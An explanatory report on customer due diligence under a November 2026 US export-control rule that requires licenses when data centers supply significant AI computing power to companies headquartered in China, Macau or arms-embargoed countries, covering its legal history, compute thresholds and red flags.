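# Customer due diligence for chip exporters and data-center operators under the November 2026 US rule on remote access to advanced chips

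## How renting computing power abroad came under US chip controls

Since November 19, 2026, anyone who sends advanced AI chips to a data center has needed a US license if they know the data center will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Because the requirement depends on the data center's customers, chip sellers and data-center operators have to find out who those customers are, who owns them and what they will do with the computing power. Compliance lawyers call this work customer due diligence, and banks call it know-your-customer checks.

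The requirement comes from *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), or the November rule, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. For nearly eighteen years before the rule, BIS had held that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. On that view, a Chinese company that could not buy a top American chip could still rent time on one in Malaysia.

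### Licenses, and why they follow a chip abroad

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Their main legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The EAR sort items into numbered classes, and whether a shipment needs a license depends on the item's class, destination, recipient and intended use. The most powerful AI chips fall in class 3A090, and the computers built around them in class 4A090.

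A license is BIS's permission for a transaction. BIS judges each exporter's application under a policy it has announced in advance, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or a case-by-case review. The policy can matter as much as the license requirement itself. In January 2026, for instance, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Those chips still need a license, but applicants now have a better chance of getting one.

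A chip stays subject to the EAR after it leaves the United States. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a *reexport*. Passing it to a new holder, or putting it to a new use, within the same foreign country is an *in-country transfer*. Either can require a license, as the first export did, even if the company responsible is foreign and has never dealt with BIS. Without these two categories, a buyer in China could get around the controls by having a willing middleman in a third country import the chips and send them on.

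Many of these chips are made in Taiwan and never pass through the United States. BIS regulates them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends the EAR to certain items made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. For advanced computing chips, that rule applies to destinations worldwide, and the November rule keeps this scope, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out.

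### From the chip designer to the user

Several companies usually stand between the designer of a chip and the person whose program runs on it. A simplified chain looks like this:

| From | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer, such as Nvidia | Foundry (the factory that makes the chip) and packager (which encloses and tests it) | Designs go out, finished chips come back |
| Chip designer | Server maker | Chips |
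| Server maker, often through a distributor | Data-center owner | Servers with the chips inside |
| Data-center owner | Cloud provider | Usually access only; the servers stay where they are |
| Cloud provider | Reseller, which rents computing power and rents it on | Access only |
| Cloud provider or reseller | User | Access only |

One company can have several of these roles. The largest cloud providers own many of their data centers and sell directly to users, while a smaller operator may rent space, machines or both.

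A user in Shanghai can log in to a data center in another country, upload data, train a model on its servers for months and download the result, without any controlled hardware crossing a border after the servers arrive. The EAR classified every step up to that arrival as an export, reexport or transfer. In the early days of cloud computing, it was unclear whether any category covered the rental contracts that followed, and in October 2008 a company wrote to BIS to ask.

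### Two letters about cloud computing

The company asked BIS five questions. On the main one, BIS (2009) replied on January 13 that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". If the provider sent the customer non-public software or manuals for using the service, those would still count as exports.

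Most of the other answers followed from the first. If a customer exported the results of its computations, the provider was not the exporter of that data. The provider also did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. But BIS kept one limit, which applies to people rather than goods. No US person may provide a service, including cloud computing, that they know will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. In the EAR, "know" covers awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, and the November rule relies on the same term.

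The remaining question concerned a restriction on remote use that was already in the EAR. A license exception called APP let companies send certain computers abroad without a license, on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, whether in person or over a network. The company argued that nobody could apply this condition to a cloud, where software spreads each customer's work across whatever machines are free. BIS agreed, and held that the condition did not apply where a provider could not tell which system a user was on. That description fit the cloud in 2008, but it fits AI training less well today, because customers commonly reserve a large, identifiable block of machines for weeks or months.

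BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the agency's 2009 reasoning to online stores whose customers run a program on the store's server and never download it. Because the foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, no software is exported, although technology might be. The opinion does not address renting chips, but it matters because BIS reviewed its 2009 position and kept it.

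Each letter addressed only the facts that one company had described, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations. The cloud industry relied on the letters anyway. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that before the November rule, US controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to places where exporting the same chips would have required a license. BIS had set out this position in writing when companies asked, though members of Congress call it a loophole, as in the headline of the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). BIS now makes claims about some rentals from before the rule that lawyers dispute.

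### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

In 2009 the question had little to do with China's access to advanced chips. That changed on October 7, 2022, when BIS created new classes for advanced chips and the computers containing them and restricted their export to China. The stated aim was to slow China's military modernization. BIS (2023) later argued that advanced chips train AI models that can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems. Although this argument is about computing power, the controls applied to the hardware that produces it.

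The first big revision came a year later and took effect on November 17, 2023. BIS extended the chip controls to several dozen more countries, mainly to stop diversion, and added five new red flags, warning signs that an exporter has to resolve before shipping. It also introduced a test based on the buyer's headquarters. Until then, a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in a country outside the controls and have it buy the chips. From November 2023 that sale needed a license too, wherever the subsidiary was, but both the subsidiary and its parent could still rent access to the chips.

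BIS knew about this. In December 2023 the software industry's trade association, BSA (2023), filed comments on a then-new rule. It wrote that it understood BIS to be considering further restrictions on "remote access" to advanced AI chips, and it reminded the agency of the advisory opinions. The November 2026 rule came almost three years later.

In its last days, the Biden administration tried a broader approach with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published on January 15, 2025. The framework would have required licenses for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world, with exceptions for favored destinations and buyers, and would have controlled the weights of some AI models (the numbers a model learns in training) for the first time. It also addressed rental indirectly, by using BIS's power over chip deliveries to get promises about who could use the chips afterwards.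 According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, the recipient in certain transactions had to certify that it would not transfer the chips outside a listed group of countries, and the certificate counted renting out servers over a network as a transfer.

Exporters never had to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement (WilmerHale, *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused*, 2025). The rule's text stayed in the regulations, however. For the most powerful chips, the rule had moved the 2023 headquarters test out of its old section and into the new worldwide license requirement. The announcement therefore left it unclear whether BIS was still enforcing the headquarters test, a problem that took a year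 to surface.

BIS answered exporters' question on May 31, 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It said that selling advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China required a license even if the buyer itself was somewhere else, because that requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS added that "bona fide operators of data centers" could go on using the chips they had until further notice. In *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) noted that the guidance did not define such an operator. They also reported that earlier in May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, had found that the 2025 announcement was a "rule" and could not formally take effect until Congress had received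 it. They expected this finding to have little practical effect because the office has no power to make BIS enforce anything.

Two other developments in 2026 dealt with remote access directly. In January, BIS relaxed its review of some chip sales to China but attached conditions. One condition, published in the Federal Register, was that the recipient use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. In the same week, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let BIS regulate remote access as well as exports, reexports and transfers. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) noted that BIS still did not consider cloud services to be exports at that time. The bill then went to the Senate, where Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced their own version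 in December 2025. They argued for it in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Senator McCormick's office, 2025) on the grounds that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address remote access".

The statute behind the November rule does not mention remote access, so BIS controls it through two things the EAR already covered, shipments and changes of use. The rule requires a license to send a chip when the sender knows that it will go into a data center serving the customers in question. It also requires a license to change the chip's use later, when an operator that had other customers takes on such customers above a set amount of computing power. The rule does not treat the rental contract itself as an export. Wiley's lawyers therefore conclude that it greatly narrows the old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. A data center that contains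 no controlled chips can still sell computing power to anyone the EAR would have let it serve before.

### The November rule

BIS released the rule on Monday, November 16, 2026, though its press release is dated November 15. In the release, BIS (2026) said that two other bodies, the National Security Council and the Treasury Department, had directed the work and written the text, which is an odd statement from the agency that issued it. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" (SI) where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", as a recent executive order requires.

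The rule has four parts:

- It requires a license for advanced computing items (the high-performance chips, and the servers containing them) that will go into data centers supplying significant computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, with an exemption for commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops.
- It requires a license to send such items to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient is a US-headquartered company or its subsidiary and the sender meets reporting conditions.
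- It leaves foundries and packagers fewer ways to overcome the presumption that an advanced chip they make for certain foreign designers is a controlled AI chip.
- It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The rule took effect on November 19, the day the Federal Register published it. Data centers already serving the affected customers have 90 days to obtain a license to continue, and a 30-day clause protects some shipments that were already in transit.

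BIS issued the rule as an *interim final rule*, which binds at once, though the agency may still change it. The public can comment until January 19, 2027. US agencies normally publish a proposal and collect comments before issuing a binding rule, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from this notice-and-comment procedure.

BIS had also issued the October 2022 controls without first consulting industry, and companies complained. They said that the government does not fully understand commercial supply chains and that consultation would help prevent unintended consequences. BIS agreed that consultation helps, but answered that six months' warning in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers six months to stockpile. The same reasoning would apply to the new requirement, since data centers could have filled up with chips before it began. BIS did give companies 30 days to prepare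 for most provisions in 2023, but in 2026 the main requirements applied on the day of publication.

Public comments on an interim final rule can lead to changes. BIS received 43 relevant comments on the October 2022 controls, and a year later it rewrote the technical definition of a controlled chip, partly to simplify the calculation. Companies had to comply with the original version until then.

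## Which customers and how much computing power trigger a license

The remote-access control is in a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. It is an *end-use control*, so whether a shipment needs a license depends on what someone will do with the item after it arrives. A company needs a license when all four of these conditions hold:

- It is exporting, reexporting or transferring an advanced computing item.
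- It knows, or is aware of a high probability, that the item will go into a data center.
- The data center will supply computing power, directly or indirectly, to or for an organization whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo.
- That computing power exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed.

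In this report, "restricted-headquarters company" means the customer in the third condition, and "significant compute" means computing power above the limit in the fourth. BIS will decide license applications case by case, without a presumption of denial.

### The chips, and products that contain them

According to Morrison Foerster, the control covers the chips in class 3A090, the computers in class 4A090, and the associated software and technology. It excludes the high-bandwidth memory in class 3A090, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. It also covers items whose class number ends in ".z". Many servers can encrypt data, which puts them in a class for encryption equipment, such as 5A002. The ".z" marks the ones that also meet the definition of an advanced chip or computer, so an encryption feature does not exempt a server from the chip controls.

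Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made product is usually outside the EAR if controlled US parts make up no more than 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent for a few heavily sanctioned destinations. Morrison Foerster reports that companies cannot use this rule under § 744.24 when anyone in the supply chain has knowledge of the forbidden use.

Suppose a German company builds a modular data center worth $100 million, puts $20 million of American chips in it, and sells it to an operator in Norway. With 20 percent US content, the module would normally fall outside the EAR. But the German company needs a license if it knows that the operator will use the module to supply significant compute to a company in Shanghai. Otherwise a seller could avoid the control by building chips into a more expensive product.

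### The customer's headquarters, not the data center's location

The new control applies to data centers "wherever located", in BIS's words, and the license requirement depends on who their customers are. According to BIS's press release, the aim is to prevent circumvention through data centers "in third countries". Some press coverage described a different rule; *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), for example, reported restrictions on shipments to "overseas data centers in countries under U.S. arms embargoes". A rule like that would have changed little, because sending advanced chips to China already required a license.

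Data centers inside the United States are an exception, because moving a chip from Texas to a data center in Virginia is neither an export nor a transfer within a foreign country. A Chinese company can therefore rent chips in Virginia without triggering the license requirement in § 744.24, although other US laws, such as sanctions, still apply.

BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", since companies that use the chips remotely now face the same headquarters test as buyers. As Morrison Foerster notes, the EAR treat Hong Kong as part of China. They list Macau separately, so the rule has to name it.

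Alibaba's top company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, but its headquarters are in Hangzhou, so it and its subsidiaries everywhere are restricted-headquarters companies. A German carmaker is not one, even if its engineers log in from an office in Shanghai, because the location and nationality of the people using the machines do not matter for this test. The test may also cover universities and government laboratories, because BIS first describes it as applying to an "entity" with its headquarters in the listed places, although elsewhere it writes of "companies".

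A start-up can also formally leave the category by moving its headquarters, for example from Beijing to Singapore, if it has no Chinese parent company. A supplier would have to judge whether the headquarters had really moved, and a registered address in Singapore would be weak evidence if the managers were all still in Beijing.

The rule's exemption for US-headquartered companies in Malaysia and the four other countries with a high risk of diversion does not apply to § 744.24. A sender needs a license if it knows that a US cloud company in Malaysia will rent 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company.

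### Chinese owners who are not the parent

The summary at the start of the rule calls for "robust due diligence" on customers, "including any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the embargoed countries or Macau. The license requirement is narrower. It refers only to headquarters and ultimate parents, and many companies have Chinese owners but no Chinese parent.

If a Shanghai investment fund holds 30 percent of the shares in a Singapore cloud customer, and a Singaporean family holds the rest and runs the company, the fund is not the customer's parent. The customer is therefore not a restricted-headquarters company, and its rental does not require a license on that ground. A supplier that followed the summary would still find out about the stake, which could matter in two ways.

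A 30 percent shareholder may in practice control a company, and so be its parent, if it has the right to appoint most of the board or has side agreements that bind the other shareholders. US financial sanctions treat a company as blocked if blocked persons own half or more of it, but BIS's statement of the headquarters test gives no percentage. A supplier therefore has to check who controls a customer as well as who owns its shares.

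The other is the use of the computing power. The control covers computing power supplied "for" a restricted-headquarters company as well as "to" one, so the Singaporean customer's rental could require a license if the customer were training a model for its Shanghai shareholder. The shareholder's stake would not prove this, but it would be a reason to ask whom the model is for.

The difference is clearer when the owner is an individual. If a resident of Shenzhen personally owns all of a Singapore company, the company has no parent and its own headquarters are in Singapore. Read literally, the test does not cover it, even though a person in China controls it completely. The summary of a rule explains the regulation but does not create a license requirement, so the narrower test should decide whether one applies. Even so, a supplier that ignored the ownership would struggle to argue later that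 it had no reason to suspect who was using the chips.

### Computing power "to or for" a company

BIS describes the forbidden use as providing "direct or indirect access" to computing power. A rental contract between a data center and a Chinese company is direct access. If a reseller in Dubai rents the machines and subleases them to the same Chinese company, the access is indirect, and the control still applies. If a research contractor runs the computations itself and delivers a finished model, the Chinese company has nothing to log in to, but the word "for" seems to cover this case.

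The control covers running advanced models as well as training them. The rule's summary emphasizes training, but BIS later writes of computing power used for "training or running" advanced models. If a Chinese developer rents servers in Malaysia to answer questions from users in Indonesia, that computing power therefore counts, even if the developer trained the model in China and none of the users are Chinese.

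The phrase "to or for" does not clearly cover or exclude a Chinese company that pays an American developer for answers from the developer's own model. Producing the answers takes computing power, and the Chinese company benefits from it. But the American developer chooses the model and controls the machines, so the arrangement looks more like buying a service than getting access to computing power.

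### How many chips make 12,000,000 TPP

BIS introduced TPP in the rule it published on October 25, 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The formula for one chip is:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

*MacTOPS* is the chip's highest theoretical rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of what a chip does when it trains or runs an AI model. The formula doubles this rate because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations, so the speed on the data sheet is usually twice the MacTOPS.

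The *bit length* is the size, in bits, of the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying the speed by the bit length makes speeds at different lengths comparable. If a chip can work at several lengths, its TPP is the highest value any of them gives. Data sheets often list a higher speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero, but the formula uses the "dense" speed.

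Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion dense operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying by 8 gives 15,832 TPP. Using 16-bit numbers gives nearly the same result, because the chip runs about half as fast but the multiplier doubles. Dividing the limit of 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives just under 758, so a customer exceeds the limit with its 758th H100.

Newer products need far fewer units. These figures use Nvidia's published speeds:

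| Product | Dense speed, in trillions of operations per second | TPP | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 1,979 (8-bit) | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 4,500 (8-bit) | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip, as used in the GB300 rack | 15,000 (4-bit) | 60,000 | 201 |
| GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 B300 chips | 1,080,000 (4-bit) | 4,320,000 | 3 |

A single rack from the generation after that comes close to the limit or passes it. Nvidia announced the Vera Rubin NVL72 in January 2026 and gives two speeds for it, which work out to about 10.1 million TPP per rack for training and 14.4 million for running models. Whether one rack is "significant" depends on which speed BIS accepts as the dense one.

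In its January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, BIS names two older chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, as falling below 21,000 TPP, the ceiling for its more lenient review of sales to China. A customer would need at least 572 chips below that ceiling to exceed the limit on remote access.

Because TPP measures speed, the length of the rental does not count. A company that rents 800 H100s for a weekend is above the limit, and one that rents 700 for three years is below it, although the second does far more computing. A limit on total operations would more closely match what it takes to train a model, but nobody could calculate that total when the chips ship, whereas a seller can work out the speed from an order and a data sheet.

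BIS says it wants to restrict computing power at a level that can train or run advanced models. A restricted-headquarters company can still train a strong model by late-2024 standards without anyone needing a license under § 744.24, but it would have to wait much longer than a competitor with tens of thousands of chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.79 million hours of chip time on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that calculates at the same speed but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. On 757 H100s, just below the limit, the same work would take about five months. Neither figure includes the earlier experiments, which also need chips.

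### One customer at a time, or all of them together

A data center may have several restricted-headquarters customers. Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s from one operator. Each has about 4.7 million TPP, well below the limit, but together they have more than 14 million. Whether the operator's next chip delivery needs a license depends on whether the limit applies to each customer or to their combined total.

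BIS's explanation of the rule supports both readings. One sentence refers to computing power supplied to "an entity", and the next to significant volumes supplied to "companies". The law firms' summaries also differ. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* uses the singular, and Morrison Foerster's summary uses the plural. The choice of singular or plural is weak evidence, since US law normally reads the singular in a statute as including the plural, and lawyers often read regulations the same way.

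The purpose of the rule provides better arguments, though they support both readings. If the limit applied to each customer separately, a large Chinese group could stay below it by renting 700 H100s through each of ten subsidiaries, unless BIS counted the subsidiaries as one customer. Counting all customers together would prevent this. It also fits the structure of the control, which depends on how a data center will use the chips rather than on what any one contract provides.

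One argument against the combined reading is that BIS justified the control by pointing to the computing power needed for advanced models. A hundred small Chinese companies with ten H100s each would together exceed the limit, but none of them could train such a model, and they have no way to pool their machines. Under the combined reading, a cloud provider with many such customers would need a license for its next chips.

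Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves restricted-headquarters customers from the rest, which fits the combined reading better. An operator that wants to be safe would add up the computing power serving all these customers and apply for a license when the total approaches 12,000,000, though some of those applications might be unnecessary.

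Separate machines would also make a customer's chips easier to count. Many cloud customers draw on a shared pool, using 50 chips one day and 2,000 the next. An operator might count the most chips the customer has ever used, the most the contract allows, or every chip the customer's work could reach, and these counts can fall on different sides of the limit. If the customer has a fixed block of 500 chips, all three counts are the same.

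### Adding up linked data centers

Morrison Foerster reports that the control adds up computing power across "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips between linked buildings. The links can be purely digital, so the buildings do not have to be near each other.

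Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Singapore and another 400 from the same operator across the border in Johor, Malaysia. It has about 6.3 million TPP at each site. If the two sites are linked, its total is 12.7 million, which puts both rentals over the limit.

Large cloud providers build their services this way, grouping data centers into regions, copying customers' data between buildings and shifting work when a building fails or fills up. An operator whose sites share only a billing system and a login page has a good argument that they are not linked. Cases in between will be hard to classify, such as a provider that copies data between two continents for safekeeping but never runs one customer's training job across both. The description lists sharing, balancing and replication together, which suggests that replication alone is not enough. Morrison Foerster identifies both the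 limit and the method of adding up sites as issues for companies to raise in comments to BIS.

The same approach leaves a gap when a customer rents from several operators. If a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators, each operator stays below the limit, but the customer has 3,500 chips in total. The company would struggle to train one large model on them because the chips have to exchange data constantly and the connections between the sites would be slow. It could easily use them for five smaller training runs, or to serve a finished model to the public, since each chip or server can handle requests independently.

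### The exception for recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which predict the products, videos or posts a person is most likely to want next and show those first. BIS cites online retailers and social media companies as examples of users, and says these functions "do not pose the same national security threat" as other uses.

The exception matters commercially because Chinese companies run some of the world's most popular shopping and video apps. ByteDance, the Beijing company that created TikTok, needs a lot of computing power just for the system that chooses videos. Without the exception, a data center abroad that ran such a system on more than 757 H100s would have needed a license.

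BIS exempts a kind of work, but the same company or chip can do several kinds. ByteDance also develops language models, and servers that rank videos can be used to train them. An operator that relies on the exception therefore needs to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is. Recommender systems and language models are also becoming more alike technically. Meta and the Chinese video company Kuaishou have both published recommender systems with designs similar to those of large language models. A shopping assistant that discusses products with shoppers and then recommends one could be a recommender system, a language model or both.

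Mixed use also affects the count. A retailer in Hangzhou might rent 1,200 H100s, using 900 for recommendations and 300 for a chatbot. If the total excludes the exempt recommendation work, only the chatbot's 4.7 million TPP counts, and the retailer is below the limit. That result follows naturally from a requirement that does not apply to recommender systems. But moving 458 chips from recommendations to the chatbot would put the retailer over the limit.

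### When the use changes after delivery

A sender assesses the four conditions when it ships the chips, but the chips may stay in use at the data center for years. A new use counts as an in-country transfer even if the chip doesn't move. Morrison Foerster explains that an operator therefore needs a license if it switches from a permitted use to supplying restricted-headquarters companies above the limit.

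For example, an operator in Thailand gets a license for 4,000 H100s and rents them all to European customers. A year later it signs a contract to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Shenzhen. Nothing has crossed a border since the original delivery, but the new contract changes the use of the chips, so the operator has to get a license before it starts the service. The data center's owner, its operator or any other party that makes the transfer can be responsible for getting the license, even if it took no part in the original purchase. A company that buys a data center second-hand therefore takes on the restriction too.

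A customer can also grow past the limit during its contract. A restricted-headquarters customer that rents 700 H100s is below the limit, but adding 100 more would put it above.

A customer's ownership can also change while its contract and machines stay the same. If a Chinese company buys a Japanese company that rents 1,000 H100s in Osaka, the customer's ultimate parent is now in China. BIS requires a license when a data center "starts providing" significant compute to a company with such a parent. The Osaka data center appears to do so on the day of the takeover, although its operator may have no advance notice of the deal.

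## What a chip exporter must find out before shipping

A chip exporter is usually further from the final user than the data-center operator is. For example, a server maker in Taiwan may never have heard of the Shenzhen company that will rent its machines in Portugal. Under § 744.24, the exporter needs a license only if it knows about the forbidden use, and Morrison Foerster notes that this depends on its knowledge at the time of the transaction. "Know" has a broader meaning here than in everyday use, so asking the buyer nothing is not the safest policy.

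### Knowledge includes what a company avoids learning

The definition of "knowledge" in part 772 of the EAR rules out that policy. It covers certainty or near certainty that a circumstance exists or will occur, and also awareness of a high probability that it does or will. BIS can infer this awareness from evidence that a company consciously disregarded facts it had or willfully avoided learning them. JD Supra's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications* points out that having "reason to know" is enough.

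Suppose a buyer tells an exporter's salesperson that most of its new site is for "an AI lab in Hangzhou". The exporter now knows enough to suspect a forbidden use, even if it doesn't know the lab's name, how many chips the lab will rent or whether the lab has signed a contract. If the exporter ships without asking more, BIS can treat the failure to ask as evidence that it knew about the forbidden use.

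Because the definition extends to future events, the exporter has to consider the data center's plans as well as its current customers, but it does not have to foresee everything. If an operator with only European customers signs up a Chinese company two years after the chips shipped, and nothing suggested this would happen at the time of shipment, the exporter did not need a license under § 744.24, although the operator now does.

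BIS explains how to apply the standard in its "Know Your Customer" guidance (*Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*), parts of which date from 1996. An exporter first checks the information it already has for red flags. If it finds none, it can generally rely on what the customer has told it. If it finds one, it has to ask about the use, the user and the destination, and then reconsider everything it knows. It can ship if the explanation is satisfactory. Otherwise, it should either drop the transaction or send BIS all the relevant information, normally in a license application, and wait. BIS warns that an exporter that ships anyway runs "the risk of having had 'knowledge'".

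A company may not keep itself ignorant, for instance by telling its sales staff to steer customers away from discussing who will use the product. BIS calls this self-blinding and usually treats it as an aggravating factor in an enforcement case. BIS can also attribute an employee's knowledge to the whole company. If an installation engineer hears that a site's main tenant is Chinese, the company may be liable even if its compliance department was never told. BIS therefore advises companies to set up procedures for reporting such information to a responsible senior official.

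Under the guidance, an exporter that sees no red flags has "no affirmative duty" to check a customer's statements unless the EAR expressly require it. But in the summary of the November rule, BIS demands "robust due diligence" whether or not there are red flags. Because the summary is not itself the regulation, an exporter with a plausible statement from its customer and no red flags could argue that it has done enough. For advanced chips, however, that exporter would rarely be free of red flags, because in 2025 BIS made missing information a red flag.

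### Red flags for advanced chips

Before the November rule, BIS's general list had 29 red flags. Many would apply to any product: the customer offers cash for something very expensive, declines routine installation or gives a freight forwarder as the final destination. Several of the later ones matter more for chips:

- The order comes from a distributor, and the exporter cannot tell who will own or use the product. BIS names advanced computing items as a case where a seller would normally know.
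- The item would have needed a license to reach its present owner, and the owner probably never had one. This red flag also covers requests for repairs and upgrades.
- A new customer shares senior managers or technical leaders with a company on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive some or all items under the EAR.
- A new customer wants a product that the supplier designed for a company now on that list.

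BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published on May 13, 2025, added eleven red flags specific to advanced chips, together with recommended checks. Arranged by subject, they look like this:

| Subject | Red flags | Recommended checks |
|---|---|---|
| Buying history | The customer first received advanced chips after October 2022, or has received far more since then | Find out when the company was incorporated |
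| Identity | It has little or no online presence; its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language; it shares an address, or has a similar one, with a party on a US restricted list; the user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company; a large order is going to a home | Ask for a business license and compare the order with the company's line of business |
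| Ownership | The exporter cannot determine where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, or the customer will not say | Trace the owners and look for headquarters in Country Group D:5 or Macau |
| Delivery | The installation address is unknown; the recipient is a business such as a bank, mail center or retailer with no obvious need for many chips; the buyer's address is in a country that requires a license | Get a signed certificate naming every party and the intended use |
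| Data center | It cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips | Get a written statement from the data center, and ideally visit it or send an independent auditor |
| Cloud users | A provider of rented computing power does not or cannot affirm that its users have no headquarters in China | Get a statement that it is not giving such companies access for training AI models |

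BIS also advises sellers to tell customers, before doing business with them, that the chips are subject to the EAR and need a license for certain countries. A customer that later diverts the chips will find it harder to claim it did not know about the restrictions.

Some red flags suggest evasion more strongly than others. BIS treats a founding date after October 2022 as a red flag because its chip controls began that month, and a front company set up to evade them would probably be younger than the controls. But many legitimate cloud companies are just as new, because demand for AI computing grew rapidly after 2022. A new company can usually address the concern by showing who its funders and customers are. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for a data center without enough electricity for the servers it has ordered, since the chips would presumably have to run somewhere else.

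The red flag about cloud users has the greatest effect on the duty to inquire. Under the general guidance, an exporter could wait until it learned of suspicious facts. Now, when it sells to a cloud provider, the provider's failure to vouch for its users is itself a red flag. The exporter therefore has to ask about those users and, if the provider refuses to vouch for them, resolve the red flag before shipping.

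The May 2025 guidance is not a regulation, and BIS presents much of it as "best practices" that need not replace a company's own methods. But an exporter that ignored a warning sign on BIS's published list would struggle to argue that it was unaware of the risk.

### Updating the 2025 checks for the November rule

BIS wrote the 2025 guidance for a narrower control. An exporter selling to a cloud provider could need a license if it knew that the provider would train AI models for Chinese companies and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A model for a Shanghai tutoring company would not normally have met the second condition. Under § 744.24, the customer's headquarters and the amount of computing power are enough to trigger the license requirement. An exporter can find out both more easily than whether a model will eventually have a military use,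 but it has many more customers to consider.

Certificates that customers signed in 2025 may now be inadequate. BIS recommended that cloud providers attest they were not giving companies headquartered in restricted places access to chips for *training* models, and the November rule also covers running them. A provider could truthfully have signed the 2025 statement while renting thousands of chips to a Chinese company to run a finished chatbot. The red flag about cloud users also mentions only China, while § 744.24 covers all of Country Group D:5 and Macau.

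BIS also recommended extra scrutiny for data centers that could power more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. A data center can exceed the new limit of 12,000,000 TPP with far less power. It takes 758 Nvidia H100s to exceed the limit, and an eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so those chips need just under one megawatt, not counting cooling. Three GB300 racks exceed the limit with about 0.4 megawatts. An exporter that looked closely only at the largest sites would therefore miss many that can supply significant compute.

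Red flag No. 28, which the AI Diffusion Rule added in January 2025, has lost its purpose. It applied to cloud providers renting out computing power to help train certain advanced AI models for customers from outside a list of favored countries. BIS reasoned that the customer might take the finished model abroad without a license, and that the provider would then have aided a violation. The provider was therefore supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. The red flag depended on class 4E091, which made the weights of such models a controlled item. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule removes that class, so a customer no longer needs a license under it to take the weights abroad.

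The November rule also amends part 732, which contains the general list of red flags. The rule's summary includes no new red flags, but an exporter should use the current version of the list.

### From the buyer to the operator's customers

Suppose a Taiwanese server maker receives an order for 20 GB300 racks from a distributor in Ireland. The distributor says they are for a data center in Portugal. Together the racks have 86.4 million TPP, more than seven times the limit.

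The distributor will not use the racks itself, so the server maker needs the name of the company that will. It has to find out where the distributor and that company are headquartered and who their ultimate parents are. Company registers and annual reports may include this information, but a private company with owners in several countries may have to supply documents. If the Portuguese operator had a parent in Beijing, the server maker would need a license under the older headquarters test, regardless of who the operator's customers were.

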